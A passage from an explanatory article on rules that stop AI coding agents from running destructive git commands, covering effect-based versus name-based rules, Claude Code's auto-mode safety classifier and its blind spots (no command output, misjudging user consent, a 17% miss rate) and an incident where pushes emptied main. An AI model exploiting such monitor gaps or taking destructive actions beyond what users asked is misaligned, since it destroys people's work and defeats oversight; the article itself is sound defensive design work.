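| `git fetch --prune` | normally allows it | blocks it if a pruned reference is the last one to some commits |
| `git filter-repo` | blocks it if it is on the list | blocks it, if the agent knows that every reference will move |

For the merged branch, the rule by effect is better, although after a squash merge the agent also needs to compare contents.

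`git fetch --prune` is the best case for judging commands by their effect, because it looks like a download and few people would ban it. Its effect also depends on the repository's settings, so a list of commands can't distinguish a fetch that deletes local tags from one that doesn't. According to Git's manual for `git fetch`, the `fetch` lines in the configuration determine which references pruning can delete. If one of those lines is `refs/tags/*:refs/tags/*`, the command also deletes every local tag that the server lacks.

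For filter-repo, a rule that names the command is safer than one based on its effect. An agent that tests `main` alone will find that a backup branch leads to the same commits and conclude that nothing is at risk, but filter-repo rewrites the backup too. The command is also rare enough that stopping for confirmation causes little disruption. When the user wants to erase old history, making the old commits unreachable is the goal, so a rule based on effect would need the user's explicit consent anyway.

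Claude Code combines the approaches. Its default rules, as printed in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), name force pushes, deleting branches on a server and rewriting history there. Since June, according to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode has also blocked `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` when the user hasn't asked to discard local work. It blocks `git commit --amend` if the agent didn't make the commit in the same session. The classifier is supposed to judge a command's real-world impact, so putting a deletion inside a script shouldn't hide it.

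But the classifier can't apply the reachability test properly. In the design Anthropic describes, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output. Leaving out the output protects the classifier from malicious text in files and web pages, but it also means that its input shows only that the agent ran `git rev-list`, not whether the command listed any commits.

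Consent is even harder to judge. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned a force push. The sample is small, but the problem now affects many more people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026.

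Checking only reachability would also have missed the Karakun accident, because every old commit was still reachable after the pushes that emptied `main`. Those pushes went through even though the developer was using auto mode and Willison's list includes direct pushes to `main`. Karakun points out that running `git diff --cached --stat` before the commit would have shown the deletions.

A sensible set of rules would require explicit permission for the few commands that destroy uncommitted files or remove git's safeguards, such as `git clean -fd`, `git stash clear`, `git reflog expire --expire=now`, `git gc --prune=now` and `git filter-repo`. A program outside the model should enforce that list. For other commands that delete or move references, the agent can run the five-step check. The server should reject force pushes to shared branches and deletions of them.
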